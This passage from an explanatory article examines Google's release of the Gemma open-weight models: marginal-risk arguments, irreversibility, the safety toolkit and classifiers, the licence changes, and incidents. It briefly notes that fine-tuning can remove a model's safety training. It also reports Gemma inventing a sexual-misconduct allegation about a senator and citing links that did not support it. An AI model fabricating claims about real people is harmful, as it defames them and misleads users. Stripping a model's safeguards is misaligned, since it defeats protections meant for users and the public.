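For Gemma 3, the team cut back the dangerous-capability tests. It reasoned that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about less capable ones, and saved in-depth testing for models that might pose a higher risk. This reasoning is sound for abilities, because a weaker model probably can't carry out an attack that a stronger one can't. It works less well for behaviour, since a small model may agree to requests that a larger one refuses. The team did test CBRN knowledge again, because the models had become better at science, and again called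 it low without giving scores.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* makes the strongest safety claims but gives the fewest numbers to support them. The team describes "major improvements" in every category of content safety, "minimal policy violations" at all model sizes, and few unjustified refusals. The team ran the tests without safety filters, which is the right way to test an open-weight model. But the report contains no violation rates, refusal rates or memorisation results, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvements were or compare them with the 2024 figures.

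## Releasing the weights, with a toolkit for developers

Google could not correct or withdraw copies of the first Gemma models once people had downloaded them, so the team had to be sure beforehand that releasing them was justified. In the technical report, Mesnard and colleagues list the benefits of the release, two risks and the precautions they took. They conclude that the release would barely change the dangers that AI already posed.

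### The case for release

The team expected free weights to lower costs for new companies and independent developers, who could use the instruction-tuned models as they were or train them further for a particular job. It also published the pretrained models, partly to encourage research on safety and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers often need the weights for this work, for example to compare a model's internal values before and after post-training.

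One risk is that somebody fine-tunes Gemma for a malicious purpose. The terms of use forbid this, but the team admits that it cannot stop people from doing so. The other risk is unintended behaviour, such as toxic language, false statements or leaks of personal data, which can harm people who use the model in good faith. Downloaded weights lack the filters that a company can add when it offers a model through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model.

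To reduce these risks, the team filtered the pretraining data, tested the models, and published a model card and a toolkit for developers. In *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), posted on the day of the release, Google says it held Gemma to a higher standard than its closed models when judging the risk of abuse, because open models have fewer safeguards.

Mesnard and colleagues concluded that Gemma would have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio" because people already had access to larger systems. They were confident that the benefits outweighed the risks, since the models would also be useful.

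### How much risk a release adds

This conclusion concerns marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the release and the risk without it. A dangerous model adds little risk if equally useful tools are easy to get. By January 2025, experts broadly agreed that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

The benchmark scores mostly support the claim for the first Gemma models. Gemma 7B scored 64.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Google's closed Gemini Ultra had already passed the human expert level of 89.8%. Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, scored 62.5%, but Gemma was well ahead of it on competition mathematics, at 24.3% to 12.7%. The team advertised that Gemma beat open models of similar size on 11 of 18 tasks. Gemma was a real improvement for someone with only a laptop, though this is easy to miss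 when comparing it with larger systems.

The comparison also leaves out whether the larger systems were open or closed. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards would find a closed model a poor substitute, because the company can refuse requests or close the account. *Gemma 2* and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* repeat the "negligible" claim but cite larger open models, which is a fairer comparison.

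The team did not publish an experiment measuring how much more Gemma would help with a harmful task than existing tools do. Such comparisons are still rare, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). OpenAI attempted one for its open model gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and judged the marginal risk small, but called the estimate noisy. It also warned that test scores do not capture other differences, such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune. Gemma was designed to be easy to run, and Google released it with fine-tuning tools for three major programming frameworks.

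This reasoning creates a larger problem when every developer uses it. Suppose ten companies each have a similar model ready to publish. Each can truthfully argue that holding back would change nothing if the other nine go ahead. If all ten publish, the world faces a new danger, even though no single release added to the risk given the other nine. Small steps can also add up. Suppose each new open model were 5% more capable than the best one before it. Ten releases would then raise the level by 63%, since 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63. OpenAI raises the same concern and recommends that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

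The argument also fails for a model at the frontier, because there is no better system to point to. Open models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), and the gap is smaller on some tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, on which gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model in August 2025. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends standardised evaluations for open models that match the frontier, and lighter measures for those well below it.

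The first Gemma models were clearly in the lighter category, but Gemma 4 is harder to place. On Arena, a site where people compare chatbots without knowing which is which, its 31B model scored 1451 in June 2026, while the best open model scored 1475 and the best closed one 1508. The 57-point gap between Gemma 4 and the best closed model means that people would prefer the closed model only about 58% of the time. Arena scores are a poor measure of danger, but the gap is small enough that the existence of larger systems no longer settles how dangerous it is to release Gemma 4. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does not repeat the "negligible" claim, and the team does not explain why.

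### A decision Google could not reverse

Mesnard and colleagues also acknowledge that the release was irreversible, that the harms of open models were "not yet well defined", and that no established framework existed for evaluating them. These admissions weaken their confidence in the conclusion. A comparison with other models may be the best evidence available when nobody knows quite which harms to look for, but it could miss some. Because a mistake in released weights is permanent, this uncertainty calls for more caution than it would with a model available only through an API.

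When Google replaced Gemma 1.0 with Gemma 1.1, anyone who had the old models could keep using them. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that a developer cannot ensure that every copy of an open model gets a safety update. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that the developer also cannot shut down the systems that others have built with the weights.

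For many users, this permanence is an advantage. The original terms required users to make "reasonable efforts" to run the latest version. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) objected, arguing that one of the main benefits of running your own model is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts. The clause was the closest thing Google had to a recall, though it was common in other model licences. Google had dropped it by 1 April 2024.

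Few recent assessments treat openness as simply good or bad. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that open weights encourage innovation, safety research and wider access, and favours a mix of open and closed development. It also says that how much risk open models add is unclear. Critics have a strong point that, after release, further training can weaken a model's safeguards and better reasoning can make misuse more practical. For a model as limited as Gemma 7B, the case for open release was stronger. The Gemma team expected the balance to change, and wrote that it might use staggered releases or other forms of access as capabilities grew.

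### The toolkit

Google released the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with the models to help developers replace some of the protection an API would provide. According to Google's overview, the toolkit had three parts and covered only English text.

The first part of the toolkit was written guidance. It advised developers to start by deciding what an application should and should not produce, then tune the model to follow that policy, add checks on inputs and outputs, test the whole system, and document the results. The policy depends on the product. A homework helper for children might block descriptions of violence that a tool for journalists needs to allow.

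The second was the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), an open-source program for examining how a model behaves. A developer can run it on a private machine or in the cloud to look at individual responses and investigate surprising ones. Google recommends it for improving prompts by experiment.

The third was a method for building safety classifiers from a small number of examples. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here acceptable or unacceptable. The developer labels a few examples according to the application's policy and trains the classifier on them. The classifier can then block a harmful request before Gemma receives it, or a harmful response before the user sees it.

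The toolkit works outside Gemma's weights, and the terms of use did not require anyone to adopt it. It helps with unintended behaviour if developers are willing to do the work, but it does not stop malicious users, who can leave the filters out. They can also remove much of the model's own safety training by training it further.

Google soon made the toolkit easier to use. In *Introducing PaliGemma, Gemma 2, and an Upgraded Responsible AI Toolkit* (May 2024), it announced new tools for evaluating safety and filtering content. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the toolkit now includes LLM Comparator, which helps developers evaluate models.

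Later in 2024, Google introduced ShieldGemma, a set of ready-made classifiers, in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*. They check inputs and outputs for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, so developers no longer have to train their own filters for these common problems. ShieldGemma 2, built on Gemma 3, does similar work for images. Google also added a library, described in *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM*, that turns a developer's criticism of a model's responses into a better prompt. These additions make safety work easier, but using them is still voluntary.

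### The terms of 2024

Google called Gemma an "open model" rather than "open source" because its licence restricted how people could use the models. Banks and Warkentin announced that organisations of any size could use them commercially, but all users had to comply with a list of prohibitions.

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* of February 2024 bans abuses such as malware, phishing, harassment and instructions for making illegal substances. It also bans defamation, pornography, undisclosed impersonation, and misleading automated decisions about matters such as credit, jobs and housing. Another clause forbids deliberately making Gemma act against the policy, which safety researchers do when they test a model's defences. The clause appears under malicious activities, so Google probably did not mean it to cover these researchers, but the policy does not explicitly exempt them. It does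 exempt scientific and artistic work from the ban on sexual content.

The April 2024 version of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* extends these restrictions to later users. Anyone who passes on Gemma or a modified version must include the restrictions in an enforceable agreement and supply a copy of the terms. The same applies to another model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like it. If a user breaks the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy.

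How far Google could enforce the terms depended on who broke them. A company with a public product could be identified and had something to lose in court, so it had good reason to comply. An anonymous user running Gemma offline had little to fear, because Google would not know about the violation. Under the terms, Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". It can do this on its own servers, but it cannot remotely control a file on someone else's computer.

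### Gemma 4 and the Apache licence

On 2 April 2026, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The licence lets people use, change and redistribute the models for any purpose, as long as they keep the required notices. In *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on its open-source blog, Google said that developers wanted more autonomy and control, and clear rights without "prescriptive terms of service".

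The law still applies to anyone who uses Gemma 4, but Google's list of prohibited uses does not apply to downloaded copies. Determined criminals were unlikely to obey that list. Google mainly loses contractual power over identifiable companies whose uses are harmful but legal. In return, businesses no longer have to worry that Google might change the policy or order them to delete a product.

The change does not cover earlier Gemma models, which Google kept under the old terms, so the restrictions on the February 2024 models remain. Access through Google's servers also has separate rules. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked about using Gemma 4 through the company's API and was told that the API terms and a prohibited use policy applied.

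### Uses and incidents since the release

The clearest early benefit of releasing the weights came from developers who adapted the models. The first Gemma models were trained mostly on English, but developers soon turned them into Navarasa 2.0, which works in 15 Indian languages. The team credits Gemma's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, with making such multilingual models easier to build.

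Releasing the weights also helped interpretability researchers. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of tools that separate the internal activity of Gemma 2 models into more understandable parts. Outside researchers have the models' weights, so they can use these tools on their own machines. There is weaker evidence that the release helped ordinary safety testing, because Cui and colleagues included Gemma 7B in their study of refusals but tested closed models in the same way.

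Later Gemma models have also been used in medicine. Farabet and Lacombe report that researchers from Yale and Google used C2S-Scale, a model built on Gemma, to find a possible route to cancer treatment. The researchers then confirmed the finding in living cells. India's National Health Authority uses Gemma 4 to convert medical reports into standard digital records. These examples don't show how much the 2024 models contributed to the benefits.

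The download figures have the same limitation. Google counted 400 million downloads by April 2026, and Farabet and Lacombe announced a billion that August. TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* points out that Google did not explain how it counted or break down the total by model, year or platform. The count excludes versions built into Android and Chrome, and one user can download a model many times, so the total does not show how many people use Gemma.

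Evidence of harm is harder to find. In both the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports, the team wrote that it had received no reports of malicious use. This is mildly reassuring, but people who misuse a model on their own computers have no reason to report it. The Gemma 4 report does not repeat the statement, but that alone does not imply that the team had received such reports.

In the best-documented incident, in autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained in a letter to Google's chief executive that Gemma had generated a false allegation of sexual misconduct against her and provided links that did not support it. She called this defamation and rejected Google's description of such errors as a known problem it was working to reduce. Her letter also mentioned a lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who accuses Google's models, including Gemma, of generating defamatory claims.

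Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for building AI applications, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted in *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), a release from Blackburn's office. Google said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there and that it had never intended the model for consumers. It kept Gemma available to developers through the API, as Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) also reported. Neither article identifies the version involved, so the incident cannot be attributed to the 2024 models.

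The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded, which could still produce the same kind of falsehood. The ban on defamation was little help because it was aimed at users who set out to defame someone, and here the model had generated the false claim in response to a question. Google later brought Gemma back to AI Studio, where it offered the 26B and 31B versions of Gemma 4 in April 2026.
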